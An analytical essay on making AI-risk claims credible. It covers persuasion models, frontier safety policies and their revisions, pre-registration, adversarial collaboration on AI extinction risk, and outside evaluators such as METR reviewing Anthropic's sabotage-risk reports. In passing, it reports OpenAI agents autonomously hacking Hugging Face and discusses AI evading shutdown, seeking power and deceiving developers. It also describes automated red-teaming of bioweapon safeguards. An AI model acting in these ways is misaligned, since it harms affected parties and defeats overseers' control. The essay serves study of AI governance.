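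A critic can use the same method. If 30% of models are dangerous and the regulator blocks any model with at least a 50% chance of being dangerous, the critic's best test flags every dangerous model and three-sevenths of the safe ones. The regulator then blocks 60 of every 100 models, and half of those blocked are safe.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience knows how often the test makes mistakes. Hardly anyone knows this for tests of AI models, which gives the designer a further advantage. If readers believe that a test passes only one-seventh of unsafe models when it really passes three-sevenths, a pass will raise their belief in safety to 75% when it should raise it only to 50%. A developer can estimate the error rate by running the test on models it has deliberately trained to be dangerous and reporting how many the test catches. This estimate is rough because a danger trained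 into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

### Capability thresholds as decision rules

A capability threshold is meant to work like a registered decision rule. The company announces in advance what it will do if a model acquires a named ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies. All twelve explain how the company may update its policy, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven discuss how to bring out a model's full ability.

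A registered rule should let outsiders reach the verdict from the evidence. The policies of the three leading American developers leave most of that judgment to the companies. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
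|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The chief executive and a designated safety officer; the board and an outside trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on the risks rivals pose anyway | An internal advisory group reviews the tests and makes recommendations; company leaders decide and a board committee oversees them | The company, with outside experts "as needed"; an unnamed "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk |
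| What evidence counts | A reasoned argument, with no fixed list of tests | Automated tests with scores set in advance, plus "holistic judgment" of all the evidence | Early warning tests with alert thresholds, expert assessments and "other sources of information" |
| How the rule can change | The chief executive and safety officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust | The company reviews risk categories periodically, and may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | The company reviews the policy at least once a year, and may move an alert threshold after a model reaches it |

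OpenAI's automated tests come closest to pre-registration, because the company sets "indicative thresholds" before it sees the scores. But its framework doesn't list those thresholds, and its leaders can weigh the scores against other evidence. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones, but only if it announces the change, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

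Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to go off before a model becomes dangerous. If one goes off and the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may raise the threshold. That may be sensible engineering, but a medical researcher who moved a registered cut-off after a positive result would lose the benefit of having registered it. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, the latest version of the framework is an improvement but still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

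The wording differs most on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of AI, that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. In Anthropic's example, if better hardware and methods normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective.

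OpenAI's highest threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has two critical levels. A model reaches the lower one if its use in AI development has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which Google DeepMind does not quantify. It reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

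Outsiders with access to a company's data could check for a twofold or fivefold speed-up more easily than for a "substantial" one. They could still disagree about what the normal rate would have been and how much of the change is due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low.

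A company's response to a crossed threshold can be just as hard to check. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company halts development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Outsiders would need to know what standard OpenAI had specified, and when, to judge whether it followed its rule, but the framework left both to the company.

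### How the rules have changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions since May 2024. These are some of the main changes, with the reasons the companies gave.

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaces tests named in advance with a duty to argue that a model is far from a threshold, and tests every six months instead of three | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and frequent deadlines left less time for thorough testing |
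| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models outgrow the level below | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk and tracks AI self-improvement separately | Persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm; self-improvement poses a distinct danger |
| May 2025 | Anthropic exempts attacks by sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk |
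| February 2026 | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do | One careful company can't keep risk low if its rivals race ahead |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds "tracked" levels below its critical ones | To catch significant risks that arise earlier |
| July 2026 | Anthropic rules that its AI research threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady, even if AI is making it much faster than it would otherwise be | Steady progress gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration |

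The February 2026 change was the largest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risk acceptable. The new policy includes industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

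Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead, and the promise ends when it no longer believes it does.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change to Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

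A revision is not in itself evidence of bad faith. People who learn something about testing should change their tests, and several revisions made the rules stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee it the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but complains, in effect, that it isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

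The timing and direction of the changes are more revealing. Anthropic exempted sophisticated insiders eight days before it first applied that security standard to a model. On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy. It clarified that threshold in April and again in July, both times ruling out readings under which a model would have crossed it sooner.

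Each of these changes has a respectable reason, and the reason for the July change is fairly persuasive, because the threshold is supposed to detect runaway progress. But a company that wanted to avoid its own rule would also have made these changes. Outsiders have less cause for suspicion when a company loosens a rule long before any model approaches the threshold.

Outsiders can judge such changes only if companies disclose them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that such weakening is hard to distinguish from legitimate adaptation without a log of changes. Anthropic publishes a log and marked-up copies of most versions, which is how critics know about the insider exemption. Criticizing only the companies that publish their changes would encourage the others not to publish theirs.

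One possible compromise would let a company tighten a rule at any time but loosen it only for models it has not yet started testing. The company could still respond to new dangers at once. It would have to follow an overcautious rule for one more model, but if that proved too burdensome, it could break the rule openly and explain why.

### Reporting standards and registered studies

Reporting standards are meant to make finished tests easier to judge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed one called STREAM after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It initially covers tests of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. A developer that follows it explains how the test relates to a real threat, how it scored the answers, how hard it tried to bring out the model's ability, how people perform on the same test, and how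 the results support its conclusion.

Readers of a report that follows STREAM would be able to tell if a test gave the model only one attempt or compared it with unusually weak human experts. But the developer could still run a test and leave it out without readers knowing, so STREAM works best alongside a list of planned tests written before testing began.

Some researchers have registered studies of AI risk in advance. Hoes and Gilardi registered their experiments on whether stories of extinction distract from AI's immediate harms. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a registered trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models and the others only the internet. The registered main outcome was completion of the core tasks, and 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet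 group completed them.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Registering the tests in advance made it much harder for an author who wanted to raise alarm to build a paper around that task.

Although the trial was registered, its result doesn't prove safety. So few people completed the tasks that a trial of this size had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. It also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have far surpassed.

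Companies can also register safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes one from February 2026, due by January 1, 2027. The company would build an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method would have to find at least as much as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people to find weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the biological-weapons bounties it had run from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October.

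The goal had a date and a demanding comparison, so it was much easier to check than a promise to improve safeguards. The scoring was weaker, because Anthropic had promised to assess its own findings, and whether they were "more substantial in aggregate" is a matter of judgment. It could have set the scoring formula in February or given both sets of findings, unlabeled, to someone else to score.

### What to register

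Claims of danger and claims of safety need different registrations, because the main risk is that the claimant will hand-pick the scenario in the first case and choose a weak test in the second.

| | Danger: "this model often covers up its mistakes" | Safety: "this model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon" |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | A pool of realistic scenarios and a random rule for drawing from it | Tools, attempts and extra training at least as good as a capable attacker would have |
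| Decision rule | The rate that would count as dangerous, and the rate at which the author would drop the claim | The smallest increase in success that would matter, and a sample large enough to detect it |
| Check on the test | A model known to be honest, which the test should clear | A model known to have the ability, which the test should catch |
| What to publish | Every scenario tried, including in pilot runs | Every set-up tried, including on earlier versions of the model |
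| If the result is unclear | Make no claim of danger | Make no claim of safety, and keep the stronger safeguards |

The sample has to be large enough to support the claim. A lab that wants to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of cases needs about 300 runs with no misbehavior. If it registers only 50 runs, the test can support just a much weaker conclusion, and readers can see that before the results come in.

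The strongest objection to fixed tests, raised by Anthropic, is that they can miss dangers nobody had thought of when the plan was written. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by reporting unplanned findings separately, as leads for the next study. An AI developer could do the same and still act on an unplanned finding if it suggests danger. But the developer should be slower to use an unplanned test to overrule a registered test that the model failed.

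A more practical obstacle is that some plans need to stay secret. A public plan for a weapons test might help someone build the weapon, and a developer could train its model on published questions. A tester can instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the plan, and show the plan itself to trusted reviewers later. Any change to the plan would produce a different code, so the reviewers could confirm that they had the original. A dishonest tester could still publish hashes of 20 plans and reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted, so an independent registry should also count the plans and record which ones the tester never revealed.

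## Opposed experts and adversarial collaboration

Like a public registry, an opponent who has the same results and wants the opposite conclusion can make it harder for a tester to hide them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts showed that two biased claimants can fully inform an audience that naively believes whatever they show it.

### When each side reveals what the other hides

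Suppose a developer and a campaign group both have the results of the same ten tests of a model, six reassuring and four alarming, and a regulator judges the model only by the results it sees. The developer publishes the six and the group publishes the four, so the regulator sees all ten. Neither side has to be even-handed, and the regulator does not have to infer anything from either side's silence. Milgrom and Roberts's result requires only that whenever the regulator is about to make a mistake, at least one side prefers the correct decision and can prove it is correct.

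This fails if one side lacks the evidence. If the group knows about only one of the four alarming results, the regulator sees six good results and one bad one, and thinks 14% of the tests went badly instead of 40%. Critics of AI companies are often in this position, because the companies run most of the tests.

If five AI companies all call their systems safe, a listener learns little more than from one, because all five have the same interest in being believed. Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, models news outlets that can leave out a candidate's policies but can't misreport them. In the model, several outlets with the same bias can still distort an election, but the distortion disappears when the outlets have opposite biases.

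### Why advocates search harder

In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole explain why hiring two partisans to find evidence can be cheaper than hiring one neutral investigator.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to tighten its AI rules, loosen them or leave them alone. Searching for reasons to tighten them takes an investigator $10,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, as does searching for reasons to loosen them. If the government gets evidence for both changes, or for neither, it leaves the rules alone. It can't observe the investigator's effort, so it pays a bonus only when the rules change.

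A single investigator who does one search earns the bonus 40% of the time. Doing both raises this only to 48%, because the two findings often cancel out. For the extra 8 points to be worth $10,000, the bonus has to be $125,000, and the government pays $60,000 on average. With two advocates, each earns the bonus 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $42,000 each is enough, and the government pays $20,000 in total on average. If each search succeeded more than half the time, no bonus would persuade the single investigator to do both.

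A company safety team that has to argue both for and against a release may have a similar problem. But this argument holds only if pay depends on the outcome. An employer who can judge the findings could instead pay for good work on either side.

### Opposed claims without proof

Opposite stakes can help an audience learn the truth even when neither side can prove anything. Suppose a campaigner and a developer both know that the true risk is 0.50, but the campaigner wants the audience to act on 0.60 and the developer wants it to act on 0.40. The campaigner gives a figure, and the developer then agrees or gives another one. Krishna and Morgan studied exchanges like this in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), and Miura describes a rule that lets the audience learn the true risk. The audience first assumes that the campaigner's figure is true. If, on that assumption, the developer would gain from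 having its own figure believed, the audience ignores the developer. Otherwise it acts on the developer's figure.

If the campaigner honestly says 0.50 and the developer prefers 0.40, the developer would gain from any figure between 0.30 and 0.50, so the audience ignores figures in that range. The audience would accept 0.30, but that is as far from 0.40 as 0.50 is, so the developer gains nothing by disagreeing.

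If the campaigner exaggerates and says 0.56, the audience ignores only figures between 0.36 and 0.56. The developer can now say 0.36, which suits it much better than 0.56. The campaigner ends up further from 0.60 than if it had told the truth, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

Krishna and Morgan found that when two experts are biased in the same direction, the audience never benefits from consulting both. If both wanted to raise alarm, for example, the second would accept the first one's exaggeration.

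The rule fails near the ends of the scale. If the true risk is 0.05 and the campaigner says 0.10, the developer would have to claim a risk of −0.10 to be believed. Krishna and Morgan therefore found that one round of messages can't reveal the true risk in every case on a scale from 0 to 1, although further rounds of rebuttal may. This is a problem for debates about extinction because, if the skeptics are right, the true risk is close to zero, where an opponent does least to discourage exaggeration.

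### Asking each expert the right question

Battaglini (2002) showed that having several questions to settle can help. Suppose a developer wants the audience to underestimate the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons by equal amounts. A biosecurity nonprofit wants it to overestimate the risk of biological weapons but has no stake in cyberattacks. The audience asks the nonprofit for the total of the two risks, and the developer how much of that total comes from biological weapons.

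The nonprofit can't raise the biological estimate because the developer supplies it. The nonprofit could inflate the total, but that would only raise the cyberattack estimate, which doesn't help it. The developer can't lower the total and gains nothing by moving risk between the two categories. Neither side therefore has a reason to misreport.

In Battaglini's model, full disclosure is possible when the two experts speak at the same time, unless their stakes point in exactly the same direction. Miura found that when they speak in turn, full disclosure again requires opposite stakes.

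### How the audience can still go wrong

Many audiences average the estimates of opposed experts, which favors the side with more room to exaggerate. Suppose the true risk is 0.30, the critic wants the audience to act on 0.40, and the developer wants it to act on 0.20. Each side exaggerates to offset the other until the developer reaches 0 and can go no lower. The critic then says 0.80, and the audience acts on 0.40. If the true risk were 0.70 and the two sides wanted 0.80 and 0.60, the critic would reach its limit of 1 first, and the developer could get 0.60 by saying 0.20.

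Opponents can also bargain with each other. In Miura's example, two experts disagree about how heavily to tax alcohol, but both could accept a low tax on wine and a high one on whiskey. Similarly, an AI company that wants light regulation and a campaign group that wants strict regulation might agree to restrict open-weight models, whose developers are not part of the negotiation.

Both sides may also share a mistake. A developer and a safety group can argue for years about whether advanced AI is controllable while both assume that it will arrive soon. Their agreement is weak evidence for that assumption if they got it from the same people, or if both would lose money and attention if it were false.

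### Agreeing on a test

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes adversarial collaboration as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. The scientists first write down exactly what they disagree about, often after each side has summarized the other's view to the other's satisfaction. They then choose a test and record what each possible result would mean for each theory. A neutral arbiter settles disputes and may run the study or analyze the data. Everyone commits in advance to publishing the result, whichever side it favors.

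Adversarial collaboration makes it harder for critics to call a test rigged when they helped design it, or for proponents to dismiss a result as irrelevant when they agreed it would count against their theory.

The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published an early example of adversarial collaboration in 2001. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, to people and found that many thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error would disappear if people estimated how many women out of 100 fit each description, and that some people had misread the word "and".

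With Mellers as arbiter, Kahneman and Hertwig found that asking for frequencies did not remove the error by itself. The error disappeared when the experimenters also used Hertwig's clearer wording and dropped some unrelated filler items. The two men interpreted this differently, and neither conceded.

In a much larger test, published in Nature in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with a large role for the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly toward the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images.

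Each theory got some predictions right. But the team did not find the lasting synchronization at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, or the general burst of prefrontal activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Neither camp gave up its theory.

Joint tests may miss the central disagreement. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of another collaboration on consciousness, looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises. Researchers may end up testing a peripheral claim that a theory's supporters could give up without abandoning the theory.

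### How often people change their minds

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations and heard from 29, representing 13 projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said that the results favored their opponent. Five complained that their opponent had not changed enough.

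Most respondents thought their adversarial collaboration was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. But everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the worst experiences are probably missing. Clark and Tetlock had also promoted the method before studying it. Their finding that it rarely produces a clear loser is more credible than the praise, because it counts against a method they had promoted.

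The lack of losers in adversarial collaborations may have an innocent explanation. An arbiter of several projects said that the results had not warranted a complete change of mind and tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. Scholars who suspect their theory is wrong may also decline to take part.

### Twenty-two people argue about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The project followed the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where months of discussion between experts and superforecasters did little to bring their forecasts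 closer.

The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with some knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and paid for the project, recommended many of them.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

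| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Much of the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after GPT-4's release.

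Averaging the final medians would be close to arbitrary, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which suits numbers of such different sizes, is about 1.5%.

### What would narrow the gap

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the most promising ones, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The figures below are group medians, so the numbers in a row may come from different people.

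| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Skeptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
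| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The question of whether METR would find the dangerous abilities did the most to bring the two sides together, but its effect was small. In the example Rosenberg and colleagues use, a skeptic puts the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant puts it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the skeptic would barely move, so the gap would widen from about 23 points to 30. If METR did not find them, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19 points. Weighted by how likely the two thought each outcome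 was, the expected gap shrinks by only about 1 point, or 5%.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 6% if it learned that alignment researchers had become much less worried, while the typical skeptic's estimate would stay the same. Members of both groups probably expected to be persuaded by whatever persuaded people whose reasoning they trusted, rather than planning to copy their peers.

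The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

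Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that near-term events explain little of the disagreement, and that much of it comes from broader views about evidence. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought that human extinction would require many unlikely things to go wrong. The concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside something smarter. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

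They also concluded that poor engagement or misunderstanding was not the main problem. They call the evidence for this "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the evidence comes from 22 hand-picked people, some of whom still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

The conditional forecasts are even less reliable. Concerned participants estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. Their median estimate was 37% after ten minutes on the question, but 17% after about an hour on nearly the same question. The disasters seemed to be a reason to raise their overall estimate of the risk in the first case, but to lower it in the second.

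### What has happened since

This is still an early result. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article, describes its subject as "the limits of adversarial collaboration", whereas the 2024 subtitle also mentioned its potential. Most of the questions run until 2030, but events have already made at least one out of date.

The mathematics question asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification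 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That appears to settle the question, although under the rules a panel decides. The skeptics had thought this outcome twice as likely as the concerned group had. But both groups had said in 2023 that it would hardly affect their estimates, so it does little to settle the argument about extinction.

The power-seeking question is harder to resolve. The qualifying behaviors include autonomous hacking, which OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. But the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system, and people could disagree about whether stopping a test run would count.

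Another question from 2023 asked whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that an AI system now ranks above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024. The company has an obvious stake, but its objection is reasonable, and the 2023 question requires both sides to answer the same 100 questions.

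The METR question stays open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator reports all three abilities sooner. Its wording may also cause trouble, because an AI that restarts itself on another rented server evades shutdown in a much weaker sense than one that breaks into a guarded data center.

### Honest or motivated disagreement?

Persistent disagreement doesn't prove bad faith. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with the same priors can't keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. The two groups in 2023 clearly had different priors, so their estimates could have stayed far apart even if everyone was honest.

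Their written forecasts make a partial test possible. If METR reports the dangerous abilities, a skeptic who promised to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% should do so. One who finds fault with the test seems more likely to be reasoning from motive, but may be right about its wording. People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some lowered them within weeks because policymakers had started paying attention.

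So far, adversarial collaboration has been better at locating disagreements than at exposing motives. That still helps an audience decide what evidence to look for. These two groups mostly agreed that AI would become powerful this century, so an audience can look instead for evidence about control and human responses. *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast debates about AI risk, similarly sorts disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A joint experiment can help with factual and causal disputes, but not with moral ones.

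An expert's response to an invitation to collaborate may be better evidence of motive than the result of the collaboration. Suppose 80% of honest experts would name a fair test that could prove them wrong, but only 40% of motivated ones would. Naming one then doubles the odds that an expert is honest, so an audience that started at 50% should move to 67%. Refusal should lower the audience's estimate from 50% to 25%, though an honest expert may refuse because no practical test exists.

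The 2023 participants appeared in print under aliases, so they could change their minds without embarrassing an employer. An AI company would have much more to lose if it said publicly which result would make it withdraw a model it was already selling.

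## Outside evaluators and their own stakes

A company that won't commit itself in front of its critics may still let an outside evaluator study its evidence in private and publish a verdict. The audience must then trust the evaluator instead of the company. This helps if the evaluator would have published a different verdict on different evidence, but evaluators have stakes too. They may want fees, future access or the goodwill of friends who work at the company.

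### Why a certifier may tell buyers very little

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) showed that an evaluator can profit from publishing almost nothing, even if it never lies. In his model, sellers know how good their products are but buyers don't. A single evaluator can learn the quality of any seller's product if the seller pays its fee, and it announces beforehand how much it will publish.

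Suppose 100 developers have models whose safety ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. The certifier charges 0.5 and publishes only a list of the developers that paid. If buyers assume the worst about unlisted models, those models sell for 0, so every developer pays the fee, even those with the worst models. Buyers then pay 0.5 for each certified model, because that is the average safety. The certifier collects 50 in fees and the developers keep nothing. Since every developer is on the list, buyers can't use it to tell which models are safer.

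If the certifier published exact grades instead, its fee would work like the publishing cost in Verrecchia's model, and only developers whose safety was more than twice the fee would pay. At the most profitable fee, 0.25, the 50 safest developers would pay and the certifier would collect 12.5, a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

In Lizzeri's model, when some products have negative value to buyers, the certifier rejects those and passes the rest, so its certificate shows only that a product meets a minimal standard. He also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

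This result depends on buyers assuming the worst about uncertified sellers, and real audiences are often more forgiving. Many evaluators of AI systems are nonprofits or government bodies that aren't trying to maximize their fees. But the result still shows why "an independent body assessed this system" is weak evidence by itself, because readers also need to know which systems would have failed.

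### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested another arrangement and sent independent teams to measure the same factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the independent teams found that 59% did.

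For two years, about half of the 473 factories in the study followed new rules. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and these reported more truthfully on factories assigned to them than on factories that had hired them. This suggests the change came from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest people. The factories under the new rules then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

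The experiment tested the new rules mostly as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Back-checks would also be harder for evaluators of AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, and a second team could rerun a benchmark or recount a survey, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will deceive its developer.

### Honest numbers and favorable conclusions

The usual auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, but money can also influence studies whose numbers are accurate. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favorable results 27% more often than other studies, and favorable conclusions 34% more often. If 60 of 100 other studies reached favorable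 conclusions, about 80 of 100 sponsored ones would.

Standard quality checks did not explain the gap, since sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most of them and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because manufacturers may pay to test the products most likely to work. But a sponsor can also choose a weak rival drug for the comparison or publish only some of its studies. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less well.

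An AI company has similar choices when it pays an evaluator or decides what the evaluator may study. A reader who checks only whether the evaluator ran the tests competently could miss the effect of those choices.

### How METR's access to Anthropic grew

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an internal critique, sample test data, and an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage work at Anthropic or elsewhere. METR followed up in writing and in interviews, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It agreed that the risk was low and judged the redactions reasonable. The published review listed three significant issues, down from six in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime.

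All of this evidence came from documents Anthropic wrote or answers it gave. An evaluator relying on such evidence can find a bad argument but would struggle to catch a company trying to deceive it.

Readers of the 2025 review saw only the corrected report. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of both the original and the revised version of another sabotage report, so that readers could see what had changed.

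METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's public record. In its updated review, METR added that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

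In September Amodei promised an embedded team of evaluators "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the arrangement with METR had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

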